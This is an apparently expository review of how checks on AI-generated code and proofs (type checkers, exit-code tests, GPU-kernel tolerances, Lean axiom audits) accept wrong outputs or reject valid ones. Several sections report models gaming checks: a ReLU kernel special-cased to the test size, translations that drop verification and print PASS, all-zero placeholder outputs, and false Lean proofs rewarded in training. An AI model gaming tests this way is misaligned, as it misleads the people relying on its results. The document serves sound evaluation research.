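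| TS2339, missing property | No | 43 | 1 (2.3%) |
| TS2554, wrong number of arguments | Yes | 28 | 1 (3.6%) |
| TS1192, default import from a module without one | Yes | 21 | 0 |
| TS1259, default import that needs another setting | Yes | 16 | 0 |

The filter could explain the low figure for TS2339, but it may not be the reason, because the system did no better on three errors that its inner loop does report. Zhou and colleagues think all four error codes tend to come from programs where the right annotation depends on code elsewhere. A program with several errors also appears in several rows, so one with a missing property may have failed because of something else.

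A direct test would be to rerun the TypeScript experiment with the four type errors reported in the inner loop, keeping the budget and the final gate the same. A higher pass rate would mean the filter had been hiding errors the model could fix, while a lower one would support the argument that these errors waste the budget.

### What strict checking changes

The inner loop, the outer loop and the final gate all run with "strict" off, so comparing them cannot reveal the errors that strict mode would catch. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran TypeScript 5.9.3 with "strict" on over the saved translations, and counted a translation as a success only if it passed both the original gate and the strict check.

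| Model | Programs | Final gate: baseline | Final gate: new system | Lead | With strict: baseline | With strict: new system | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 150 | 33.3% | 46.0% | 12.7 | 20.7% | 26.7% | 6.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100 | 50.0% | 58.0% | 8.0 | 30.0% | 36.0% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 | 57.0% | 66.0% | 9.0 | 34.0% | 42.0% | 8.0 |

In all six cases, strict mode rejected between 36% and 42% of the translations that had passed the final gate. The two methods lost similar shares, so the new system stayed ahead with every model. Its lead with Qwen3-4B fell from 12.7 points to 6.0, mostly because removing a similar share of both methods' successes also shrinks the gap between them. If both had lost exactly 40%, the lead would have fallen to 7.6.

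The paper concludes that the advantage holds under strict checking. The direction is the same for all three models, but the differences are now only 6 to 9 programs, and the paper reports no significance test for them. With Gemma, even the 8-point lead at the original gate could easily be chance (p = 0.20).

Scoring with "strict" off is a little surprising, because the researchers used strict mode to choose the benchmark. They took JavaScript packages from Yee and Guha's collection and excluded any that already passed tsc in strict mode, reasoning that these left nothing to translate. A reader who knows this might assume that success means passing the same test. For Qwen3-4B, that reader would overstate the new system's result by 19 points.

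Yee and Guha had found a larger gap of this kind in earlier work on adding types to JavaScript. Researchers usually scored a model by the share of its annotations that matched those written by programmers. By that measure, DeepTyper scored 57% and LambdaNet 64%. Yee and Guha instead inserted the predicted types into 513 packages and ran the compiler. With the best of three models, 69% of files passed but only 21% of packages did, since one wrong annotation is enough to make a package fail. The older score could also be too harsh, because it counted `string | number` as wrong if the programmer had written `number | string`, which means the same thing.

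### Compiling and working correctly

Even strict mode only checks types. Type annotations don't affect how a TypeScript program runs, but a model that rewrites a whole file may change other code too. Zhou and colleagues could not measure how often this happened because the JavaScript packages have no executable tests.

For each C program, a language model wrote 25 test inputs, and then a fuzzer, a tool that mutates inputs to reach new parts of a program, produced more. On average, the tests ran 93.4% of a program's lines. A Rust translation counted as fully correct if it compiled and gave the same output as the C program on every input.

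| Qwen3-4B, 300 C programs | Baseline | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 217 (72.3%) | 246 (82.0%) |
| Fully correct | 28 (9.3%) | 25 (8.3%) |
| Fully correct, among those that compile | 13.0% | 10.2% |
| Average share of tests passed | 23.9% | 22.4% |

The new system produced 29 more programs that compile but three fewer that work. Requiring a match on every input only partly explains the low success rates, because even the average share of tests passed, which gives credit for partial success, is below a quarter for both methods.

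The new system compiles more of the difficult cases, which may also be harder to get right, and that alone could lower the share of its compiling programs that are fully correct. On the 195 programs that both methods compiled, the baseline was fully correct on 12.3% and the new system on 10.8%, a difference chance could easily explain (p = 0.55).

These tests give no evidence that the extra compile checks damaged the programs, but Zhou and colleagues go too far in saying that the results "rule out a hidden behavioral regression". The 95% confidence interval for the difference in tests passed runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 2.3, so the data are compatible with either a modest loss or a small benefit.

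With the Gemma model, 93.5% of the baseline's translations of 200 C programs compiled, compared with 86.0% of the new system's, a statistically significant loss. Yet each method produced 30 fully correct translations. With another model, the new system raised the compile rate by about ten points, and the number of working programs also barely changed.

Removing the filters would not close this gap. The compiler checks types and memory use, so a function that always returns zero can pass. None of the messages that the inner loop discards, or that strict mode would add, are about whether the output is correct.

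### A type checker that rejects valid programs

The filters make a check more lenient than the final gate, but Mündler and colleagues propose type-constrained decoding, in which the check during generation is stricter. They wrote their own type checker for unfinished code and apply it to each token (a word or fragment) the model produces. If a token would make it impossible to finish a well-typed program, the system discards it and draws another.

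The checker searches a graph of types linked by operations to decide whether an expression can still get the right type. In the `parseInt` example, it starts from "number" and finds that numbers have a `toString` function that returns a string. So it allows `.toString()` and blocks `, 10)`.

Their implementation has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with more than 427,000 in the TypeScript compiler, and covers only part of the language. It does not support user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions that appear later in the file. It blocks tokens that would use an unsupported feature. As a result, nearly every program the model finishes is valid, but the blocking also rules out many valid programs.

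In the reported results, the method cut compile errors by 75% on a TypeScript version of HumanEval and 56% on a TypeScript version of MBPP when the task was to write a function from a description. Functional correctness, the share of programs that pass the unit tests, rose by a relative 3.5% on average. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8%.

To produce these figures, Mündler and colleagues first generated every program without the type checker and kept those that compiled. They used type-constrained decoding only to regenerate the failures. They say they did this to imitate a checker that supports the whole language. But a program that compiled on the first try never went through the type checker used in decoding, even if it had features that checker doesn't support, so the checker's false rejections could do little to lower the score. Failed programs also got a second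 try under this procedure, but not with the unconstrained model. If the second try used fresh randomness, part of the gain may come from the retry itself.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues tested the same checker on the same six models but applied it to every program. They ran each setting ten times at three temperatures (higher temperatures make the model's choices more random). Unconstrained generation passed the unit tests more often in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the temperature Mündler and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 32B solved 81.5% of HumanEval problems without the checker and 74.7% with it.

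The most likely reason for the reversal is false rejection. Biagiola and colleagues ran the built-in checker on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that compiled. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. False acceptances were rare by comparison. Excluding runs that exceeded the time or token limit, 0.69% of the constrained outputs were invalid.

One of the rejected programs counts even and odd palindromes. It calls a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows. Under constrained decoding, the checker blocks the name after the letters "is" because no such function exists yet. The model instead completes the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It then writes a helper function that nothing calls, and the finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeats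 itself until it reaches the limit.

Measuring only compile rates would have missed some of this damage. With CodeLlama 34B at the highest temperature, the checker raised the share of programs that compile from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share that passed the unit tests fell from 40.8% to 39.4%.

Biagiola and colleagues then tried training the models to write programs that the checker accepts. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, this raised the constrained result from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% that the trained model reached without constraints. The researchers attribute part of the gain to fewer checker crashes, so false rejection does not explain all of the original gap. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap nearly closed, but mainly because training lowered the unconstrained result from 35.7% to 32.8%. The reward depended only on passing the type checker, so the model could earn it with programs that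 did not solve the task.

### Too loose or too strict during generation

Biagiola and colleagues tested their explanation more directly with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. They built a checker that allows everything in TOML's grammar. It is slightly looser than the final grader because it accepts files that define the same key twice. With this checker, Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly correct files rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B improved by one point, and a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed at 62.5%.

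They then made a single change, forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. Removing that space never changes a file's meaning. Gemma's result fell to 28.6% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's to 1.9%, with 97% of the stronger model's runs hitting the time or token limit. Forbidding comments, which the models seldom needed, made almost no difference. The harm from a false rejection therefore depends on how often the model would otherwise write what the checker forbids.

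A loose inner check can be the safer choice when a strict checker does the scoring, partly because the errors it misses can still be corrected. In Zhou and colleagues' system, if the inner loop misses a type error, the outer loop still reports it and the model can try again. But if a checker blocks a valid program at every attempt, no later stage can recover it.

Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, build filters for the errors a particular model tends to make. They compile a sample of the model's programs, group the failures by error, and ask a larger model to write short functions that recognise each kind of failure from the beginning of a program. These functions are allowed to reject valid code if the model hardly ever writes it. For example, one rejects any output that starts with blank space. TypeScript allows this, but when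 Qwen2.5-1.5B started that way, the function body it wrote was almost always empty.

The filters have to be fitted to each model, and they do not always work. They caught 99.3% of the invalid TypeScript programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 4.0% of those from Gemma3-12B. For the Qwen model, they raised the compile rate by more than 60%. The training examples came from the TypeScript compiler, which was also the final grader, so the compile rate does not measure how many of the additional programs solve the task.

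## Checks that run the program but do not judge its output

A compiler never runs the program, so the next step is to run it. When a program ends, it passes the operating system a number called an exit code, and by convention zero means success. A simple check accepts a program if it exits with code zero and prints no failure message, such as the word FAIL.

This rule catches crashes and wrong results that the program itself detects and reports, but it does not compare the output with the correct answer. A program that should add the numbers from 1 to 100 passes if it prints 4950 instead of 5050, or if it prints nothing.

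### Weak proxies in automated program repair

Researchers ran into this problem before language models wrote code. In the early 2010s, systems such as GenProg repaired C programs by trying many small edits and keeping any version that passed the program's tests. GenProg chose edits with a genetic algorithm, RSRepair chose them at random, and AE tried to skip edits equivalent to ones it had already tested. GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs.

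*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) applied the published patches, reran the original test inputs, and compared the results with the correct output. Most patches failed: 304 of GenProg's 414, 76 of the 120 RSRepair patches examined, and 27 of AE's 54.

They traced the failures to "weak proxies", acceptance tests that check for something weaker than correct output. In the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only the exit code. GenProg had accepted 155 libtiff patches, and 137 of them gave wrong output on at least one test.

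For the PHP interpreter, the fault was in GenProg's test harness. The harness used the patched interpreter to run a test script written in PHP, so a bad patch could change how the script behaved. The harness also read only part of the status number that the operating system returned, and that part is zero when a crash kills the script. A patch could therefore pass by crashing the interpreter. To prevent such mistakes, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends keeping each test's result and the logs, so that an evaluator can tell a completed run from a skipped test.

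| System | Bugs attempted | Reported fixed | Fixed when outputs are compared | Correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's count fell from 55 to 18 because its loop checked less than the tests were supposed to check. It fell further, from 18 to 2, because the tests covered too little, and comparing every output would not have prevented this second drop. RSRepair's figures may be slightly low because Qi and colleagues examined only its first five patches for each bug.

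Most of the patches that did pass only removed something. Of GenProg's 110 passing patches, 104 were equivalent to deleting a piece of code or returning early from a function. Typically one test used a faulty feature that no other test depended on, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking the others. Some libtiff patches removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code.

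Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes statements, inserts early returns, or fixes a condition as always true or always false. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, which is at least as many as any of the three more elaborate systems. Because Kali ran with the weak proxies repaired, its success shows how little the tests themselves required. (Evaluators can use such trivial programs to audit other checkers too.)

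A stricter check in the loop did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs where it had produced them. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it found none. GenProg may rarely have been able to express a correct fix. A later system could express correct fixes for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those fixes were among the edits GenProg could make. On most bugs, then, GenProg was like the model given impossible tasks in the earlier example, where any accepted solution is wrong.

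### The same rule in a language-model loop

The translation system of Shen and colleagues relies on a similar rule. They took 30 programs from HeCBench, a collection of parallel programs, and translated them in all six directions among CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, using three open models. Six of the programs have no OpenMP version to translate from. After each run, the loop does one of four things:

- If the exit code is zero and the output has no failure marker, it accepts the program as "equivalent".
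- If the exit code is zero but a failure marker appears, it asks the model to fix the numerical logic.
- If the exit code is not zero, it asks the model to fix a crash.
- If the program runs out of time, it reruns it with smaller numeric arguments, up to five times by default.

The loop allows nine repairs in all. Its acceptance rule does not compare the translation's output with the original's, although the word "equivalent" suggests such a comparison and the paper's introduction describes one.

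The rule depends on the translated program to report its own errors, so, as with the patched PHP interpreter, the code being tested helps determine whether it passes. Some of the original programs compare their results with a reference calculation and print PASS or FAIL. This comparison has to be translated too, and if the model leaves it out, a wrong result produces no failure marker.

The paper's main results table calls the share of accepted programs "correctness", and the text calls it "verified correctness". Shen and colleagues do state later that the simple in-loop check produced these figures. The language model's later regrading of 999 saved outputs, from this system and the older LASSI, gives this table:

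| | Regrader passes | Regrader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop accepted | 583 | 117 | 700 |
| Loop rejected | 0 | 299 | 299 |
| Total | 583 | 416 | 999 |

The inflation is 11.7 points. The 117 accepted programs that failed regrading make up 16.7% of the 700 accepted programs, which is the chance that an accepted program is bad. They also make up 28.1% of the 416 programs that failed regrading, which is the chance that a bad program had been accepted. This second rate resembles f in the earlier formulas, but f applies to a single attempt, while this rate counts each program once, however many earlier versions the loop rejected.

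| System | Model | Loop accepts | Regrader passes | Drop (points) | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 71.4% | 17.3 | 29 |
| Shen and colleagues | GLM 5.2 | 78.6% | 68.5% | 10.1 | 17 |
| Shen and colleagues | Kimi K2.7 Code | 94.6% | 86.3% | 8.3 | 14 |
| LASSI | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.5% | 46.4% | 19.1 | 32 |
| LASSI | GLM 5.2 | 34.5% | 28.0% | 6.5 | 11 |
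| LASSI | Kimi K2.7 Code | 57.9% | 49.1% | 8.8 | 14 |

The new system still leads by 25 to 41 points with every model. The paper also reports that the system beats LASSI in all 18 combinations of model and direction, but only the in-loop check supports that claim, because the paper does not break down the regraded results by direction.

The new system does better than LASSI on one error rate and worse on the other. The regrader rejected 14% of the programs accepted by the new system's loop and 22% of those accepted by LASSI's. But of the programs that failed regrading, the new system's loop had accepted 48% and LASSI's had accepted 20%. More effective repair would produce this pattern, because the errors left after repair would mostly be ones that the loop's check does not detect.

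The same caution applies to the paper's evidence for repair. In translation from OpenMP to SYCL, the hardest direction, at most 12.5% of first drafts passed, while 58% to 79% passed within nine repairs, depending on the model. Shen and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to repair, but they measured it with the same check that guided the repairs. They don't report how many of the 117 false acceptances came from late repair rounds.

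### How the wrong programs passed

Three kinds of fault account for 84 of the 117 false acceptances.

| Fault | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in place of the real computation | 31 | The program only fills its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | An image program is off by as much as 255 per channel |
| Verification skipped | 25 | The program prints PASS after the model removed the comparison |
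| Wrong parameter | 12 | A constant is fixed at 0.3 although the test supplies 0.001 |
| Index, buffer or memory error | 9 | The program ignores one dimension of the data |
| Random-number error | 4 | Each thread gets a seed, when each element should |
| Main computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time is not a number |
| Other | 6 | |

Comparing the output with the original program's would probably have caught many of these, including the zeros and the image error. Shen and colleagues had already run the originals to obtain reference outputs, so they had much of what a stricter check needed. The comparison would have had to allow for rounding differences and ignore text such as running times.

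### How far to trust the regrader

The regrader was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had also written a third of the programs. A model may make the same mistake about a program when judging it as when translating it. DeepSeek rejected 24% of its own accepted programs, against 15% for GLM and 11% for Kimi, so there is no sign that it favoured its own work. But the share of its accepted programs that were wrong may be higher than 24%, because it may have missed some of its own errors.

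The regrader's median self-rated confidence was 0.95 out of 1, and only 57 of its 999 verdicts fell below 0.8. Shen and colleagues suggest that people check the least certain verdicts but report no such check. The zero in the table is also weak evidence, given the regrader's instructions.

Another model might have given quite different numbers. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had two models judge 453 GPU kernels (programs that run on a graphics processor), all of which had passed a hardened set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 as cheating and GPT-5.5 flagged 40, but they agreed on only six, and a manual review cleared two of those. Even the eight that only Claude flagged used incorrect algebra, whose results happened to fall within the tests' tolerance.

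The count of 117 is therefore an estimate. If a third of those rejections were mistaken, the loops would still have overstated the pass rate by about eight points. Any errors the regrader missed would increase that overstatement.

### When the comparison is too loose to matter

A check can compare outputs and still accept a program that computes nothing. This has happened in KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 problems that gives a model an operation written in the machine-learning library PyTorch and asks for a faster GPU kernel. The benchmark runs both versions on random inputs and accepts the kernel if every element satisfies

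|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|

where o is the kernel's output, r is the reference output, and atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum.

KernelBench originally set both its absolute and relative tolerances to 0.01. One of its problems applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, to rows of 393,216 numbers. The average correct output is about 0.0000025, or one four-thousandth of the absolute tolerance. A kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes every time, as Du, Luu and colleagues point out in *Measuring the Checker* (2026). *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two generated kernels that had passed this way.

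KernelBench now uses a tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and keeps 0.01 for 16-bit ones. Even 0.0001 is about 40 times the average softmax output, so an output of all zeros still passes.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that did nothing but were marked correct because the evaluation code read their output from memory that still held the reference answer. The values matched exactly, so a stricter tolerance would not have caught these kernels.

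### Pass rates before and after tightening

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran KernelBench's check on 2,638 generated kernels that another project's pipeline had already accepted. Of these, 93.7% passed with a tolerance of 0.01, and 84.6% passed with the newer, tighter tolerance of 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers.

They also ran a much stricter verifier of their own, which tries other input sizes, extreme values and repeated runs. At the old tolerance, KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected 14 that the verifier passed. The tighter tolerance reduced the 1,487 only to 1,263, because most of the faults behind these disagreements have little to do with rounding. The most common fault is returning a finite number where the reference returns infinity or "not a number".

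Whether that is an error depends on the kernel's purpose, since its author may never have meant to support such inputs. Ignoring this fault would lower the share of kernels the verifier rejects from 62.1% to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 broken, 8 dependent on the tolerance chosen, and 7 outside the verifier's proper scope. The 1,487 therefore probably include some kernels that most users would accept.

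A tighter tolerance can also reject good kernels. Zhang and colleagues scored seven models at 0.001 and at 0.0001, counting a problem as solved if at least one of five kernels passed. These are the results for the 100 problems that involve a single operation:

| Model | Tolerance 0.001 | Tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% |
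| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% |

The change moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from sixth place to a tie for first. It also raises the measured average speed of GPT-5.5's kernels from 0.90 to 1.25 times that of PyTorch, because the stricter check removes problems that involve long sums, on which the kernels tend to be slow.

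Zhang and colleagues prefer a limit of 0.001, arguing that 0.0001 rejects valid kernels that add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. They estimate the rounding error of a sum of N numbers as ε√N, where ε is the largest relative error of one rounding step. For a million numbers they get 0.00012, just over the 0.0001 limit. But their ε is twice the correct value for 32-bit numbers. The correct value gives 0.00006, which is under the limit. The error from several such sums in a row could still exceed it, so the argument may hold for some problems. Inspecting the kernels that fail only at 0.0001 would show how many are valid.

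### Choosing a tolerance

Du and colleagues tested KernelBench's check by putting small faults into correct kernels. They kept 7,384 faults for which they found at least one valid input that exposed the error. With five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, the check missed 16.9% of them. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as keeping a running total in too few bits.

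Zhang and colleagues' hardened check, which uses a tolerance of 0.001 and four sets of inputs, caught 8.5 points more, 4.5 from the tighter tolerance and 4.0 from the additional inputs. Some faults can be caught only by changing the inputs. For example, ReLU only changes negative numbers, which it sets to zero, and KernelBench's standard inputs are never negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the size used in the test. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speedup of 374 times, but failed when given negative inputs.

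Harsher inputs can also make a checker reject correct kernels. When Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that tests kernels on numbers of widely varying size, it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Large positive and negative numbers can nearly cancel in a sum, which leaves a small result with a relatively large rounding error.

No single tolerance suits every input. In *Beyond atol and rtol*, Shi (2026) found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from the library Liger-Kernel. The reference was often less accurate than the kernel. In one case the true value was about 0.0014649 and the kernel returned 0.0014648, while the 16-bit PyTorch reference gave 0.0018158. But tolerances can also be too loose. The developers of vLLM, software for running language models, set both tolerances to 0.5 in one test. The test missed a memory error that corrupted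 outputs, partly because of these tolerances and partly because it checked only a small part of the output.

Shi instead calculates an allowed error for each output element from the input and the rounding steps that produce the element. On one GPU, this method detected 116 of 124 injected faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. The tester must write a reference program that marks where each rounding step occurs, and the guarantee against false alarms holds only if the hardware rounds as the method assumes.

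## Proof checkers that accept unfinished proofs

Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs that someone tries, a machine-checked proof can cover every input, and it needs no tolerance. But proof languages let an author compile a file with part of a proof unfinished, so a loop that checks only whether the file compiles can accept an incomplete proof.

### What a machine-checked proof is

Lean is a programming language that people also use to write mathematics. A user states a theorem in exact notation and writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. In benchmarks such as PutnamBench, which takes its problems from an American undergraduate competition, a model receives a theorem stated in Lean and must write the proof.

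Dafny and Verus apply the same idea to software. Dafny is a language with a built-in verifier, while Verus verifies programs written in Rust. The author gives each function a contract. Its `requires` clauses describe the permitted inputs, and its `ensures` clauses describe what must be true of the result. The verifier turns the code and the contract into logical formulas, which an automatic solver tries to prove. This Verus function returns the larger of two numbers:

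```rust
fn larger(a: u32, b: u32) -> (r: u32)
    ensures r >= a, r >= b,
{
    if a >= b { a } else { b }
}
```

Verus can prove that the result is at least as large as each input, for every pair of 32-bit numbers.

Lean, Dafny and Verus all let the author assume a fact instead of proving it. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` adds a fact that the verifier takes as true. If the body of `larger` were `assume(false); 0`, Verus would accept a function that always returns 0, because anything follows from a false statement. Verus also has `admit`, which accepts the current goal without proof, and `external_body`, which makes the verifier accept a function's contract without checking its code.

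These features have legitimate uses. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that the features let users state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and other things outside the verified code. They also let users sketch a long proof and fill in the hard steps later. But they mean that a file can compile even though its theorem hasn't been proved.

### Four levels of check in Lean

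The following Lean code "proves" that 3 × 3 equals 3 + 3.

```lean
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n * n = n + n := by
  sorry

theorem answer : 3 * 3 = 3 + 3 := helper 3
```

The loosest check is whether Lean reports an error. A proof that contains `sorry` passes, because `sorry` produces only a warning.

A stricter check also searches the text for the word `sorry`. This would reject the code above, but if `helper` and its `sorry` were in another file, a scan of the file with `answer` would miss it. Benchmarks can create this situation themselves, because many store each problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and Lean lets other code cite that theorem as if it were proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which checks that the statement is well formed but does not let other code cite it.

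An evaluator can also build the whole project with Lean's standard build tool. Generation loops usually send proofs to an interactive checker, which keeps copies of Lean running to check many attempts quickly. A full build avoids any faults in the interactive checker, but it too can succeed when a proof contains `sorry`, with only a warning.

The strictest of the four checks uses Lean to list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the theorem depends on. If the proof has a gap, even in a lemma several files away, the output of `#print axioms answer` includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. A normal proof may depend on three standard axioms, so the evaluator needs a list of allowed axioms.

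| What the author did | No error message | Scan of the submitted file | Full build | Axiom listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote `sorry` in the proof | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts, with a warning | Rejects |
| Cited an unproved lemma from another file | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, with a warning | Rejects |
| Declared a new axiom | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects, unless the axiom is on the list |
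| Proved a statement that leaves out part of the problem | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Whether to accept some entries on the list is a matter of judgement. The command `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler being correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements, and they advise evaluators to forbid or restrict the command. An axiom may also come from the benchmark itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' automatic checker recorded 199 cases of unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. A model can pass such a problem by citing the axiom.

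The Lean community has released comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a conservative list of axioms and forbids potentially unsafe commands such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider it an important step but say that it can still miss false proofs, including those that rely on the bug behind the results below.

### What an axiom listing removed

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, compared two ways of spending a fixed number of proof attempts on a problem. The simpler one, whole-proof sampling, asks a model for 32 or 128 separate proofs. The other is a tree search, in which the same model also plans:

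1. The model proposes four possible next steps for the proof, in plain English.
2. It rates each step from 0 to 100 five times. The system averages the ratings and scales them to between 0 and 1.
3. It writes complete Lean proofs that follow each step, two per step with a budget of 32 attempts and eight with a budget of 128.
4. A server compiles each proof and scans it for `sorry`.
5. The step's reward is its rating plus the share of its proofs that passed. The search then chooses where to continue, favouring branches with high average rewards but also trying those it has seldom visited.

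The search goes through this cycle four times, which gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 proofs with the smaller budget.

A false acceptance can do more harm here than in plain sampling because it also raises the reward of the branch that produced it. With two proofs per step, one false acceptance adds 0.5 to the reward, the same amount that a 50-point increase in the rating would add.

For the audit, Vamshi and Yang added the axiom command to every proof that had compiled, and compiled it again. They rejected a proof if the theorem depended on `sorryAx`. These are the results for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

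| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With four times as many attempts, sampling appeared to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one. We would expect this pattern from the formula for repeated attempts on a hard benchmark, where most extra acceptances come from problems the model cannot solve.

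The audit also reversed a ranking. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, another model in the study, used tree search to solve 26 problems with 32 attempts and 36 with 128, and lost none of them in the audit. DeepSeek's model led by 27 to 26 and 44 to 36 before the audit, but trailed by 16 to 26 and 25 to 36 after it.

Tree search still outperformed sampling. With DeepSeek's model, its lead shrank from 14 problems to 7 at the smaller budget, where it solved 1.8 times as many problems as sampling, and from 26 to 15 at the larger budget, where it solved 2.5 times as many. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

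Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the extra false proofs to the search, and the table gives little evidence for doing so, since at 128 attempts the audit removed almost the same share from both methods. The search may still have wasted effort on branches with falsely high rewards. Rerunning it with the axiom listing inside the loop could test this. That would add little work, because the listing takes one added line and, at most, a second compilation of the few proofs that pass.

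Using the stricter check during sampling would not have changed the result. The attempts were independent, the system did not stop at the first accepted proof, and the audit covered every proof that compiled, so it could still count any genuine proof among the 128.

All the false proofs came from DeepSeek's model on one benchmark. The audit found none from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, and none from DeepSeek's model on two sets of physics problems or on MiniF2F, an easier set of competition problems. A spot check on MiniF2F would have made the text scan look good enough.

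### The bug behind the false proofs

The false proofs came from a bug in Lean. One of Lean's commands searches the library for a result that would finish the current step. In versions before 4.20.0, this command could leave the step unproved without the usual warning from Lean and without the word `sorry` appearing in the author's text. Vamshi and Yang used version 4.15.0.

Vamshi and Yang print one of the rejected proofs, for a problem about towers of powers of 2. It looks like an ordinary proof by induction, but nothing proves the inductive step. Its axiom listing shows the three standard axioms and `sorryAx`. When they deleted the search command, the file no longer compiled.

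In some examples that Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined, the bug instead caused Lean to leave the theorem unregistered without reporting an error. Requesting the axioms of a nonexistent theorem produces an error, so an audit should check for `sorryAx` and also count a failed axiom listing as a failed proof.

DeepSeek's researchers had described the problem in their technical report on the model. They had trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each proof that Lean accepted. If false proofs earned that reward, training would have made them more common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that models trained this way will exploit any loophole that increases the reward. That may be too strong, since the developers of the Goedel and Kimina models also used reinforcement learning, and the audit found no false proofs from either model.

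### Grading a baseline again with a stricter check

A researcher who adopts a stricter check also has to decide what to do about older results. Baba, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with *Prover Agent*, a system that drafts a proof in plain language, translates it into Lean, and repairs it using Lean's error messages. Because they knew of the search-command bug and a separate bug in the interactive checker, they checked proofs with a full build and confirmed that none used the search command. The extra condition was sensible because a full build runs the same version of Lean, so a bug in Lean itself could affect it too.

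Because a published score for a competing model might have come from a looser check, Baba and colleagues reran Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with its developers' official prompts and the same settings as their own system. It solved 85.7% of MiniF2F with 512 attempts per problem. Their system, using the same model to write the Lean proofs, solved 86.5% with 260 attempts. For DeepSeek's model, they used figures from the revised technical report, which DeepSeek's researchers had corrected for the bug.

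Those corrected figures, 9 problems solved at 32 attempts and 10 at 128, match Vamshi and Yang's audited counts for sampling. The two papers also agree on the Goedel model, with 18 and 22. The agreement is a little surprising, because Vamshi and Yang used a newer version of Lean and different prompts.

Scores can change on a rerun for reasons other than the check. Vamshi and Yang cite an experiment in which a larger Goedel model solved 90% of MiniF2F with one version of Lean's mathematical library and 80% with a later one. Models learn the names and conventions of the library version they trained on, and proofs that depend on old names can fail after an update. To measure only false acceptances, an evaluator would have to list the axioms used by the saved proofs under the original library version.

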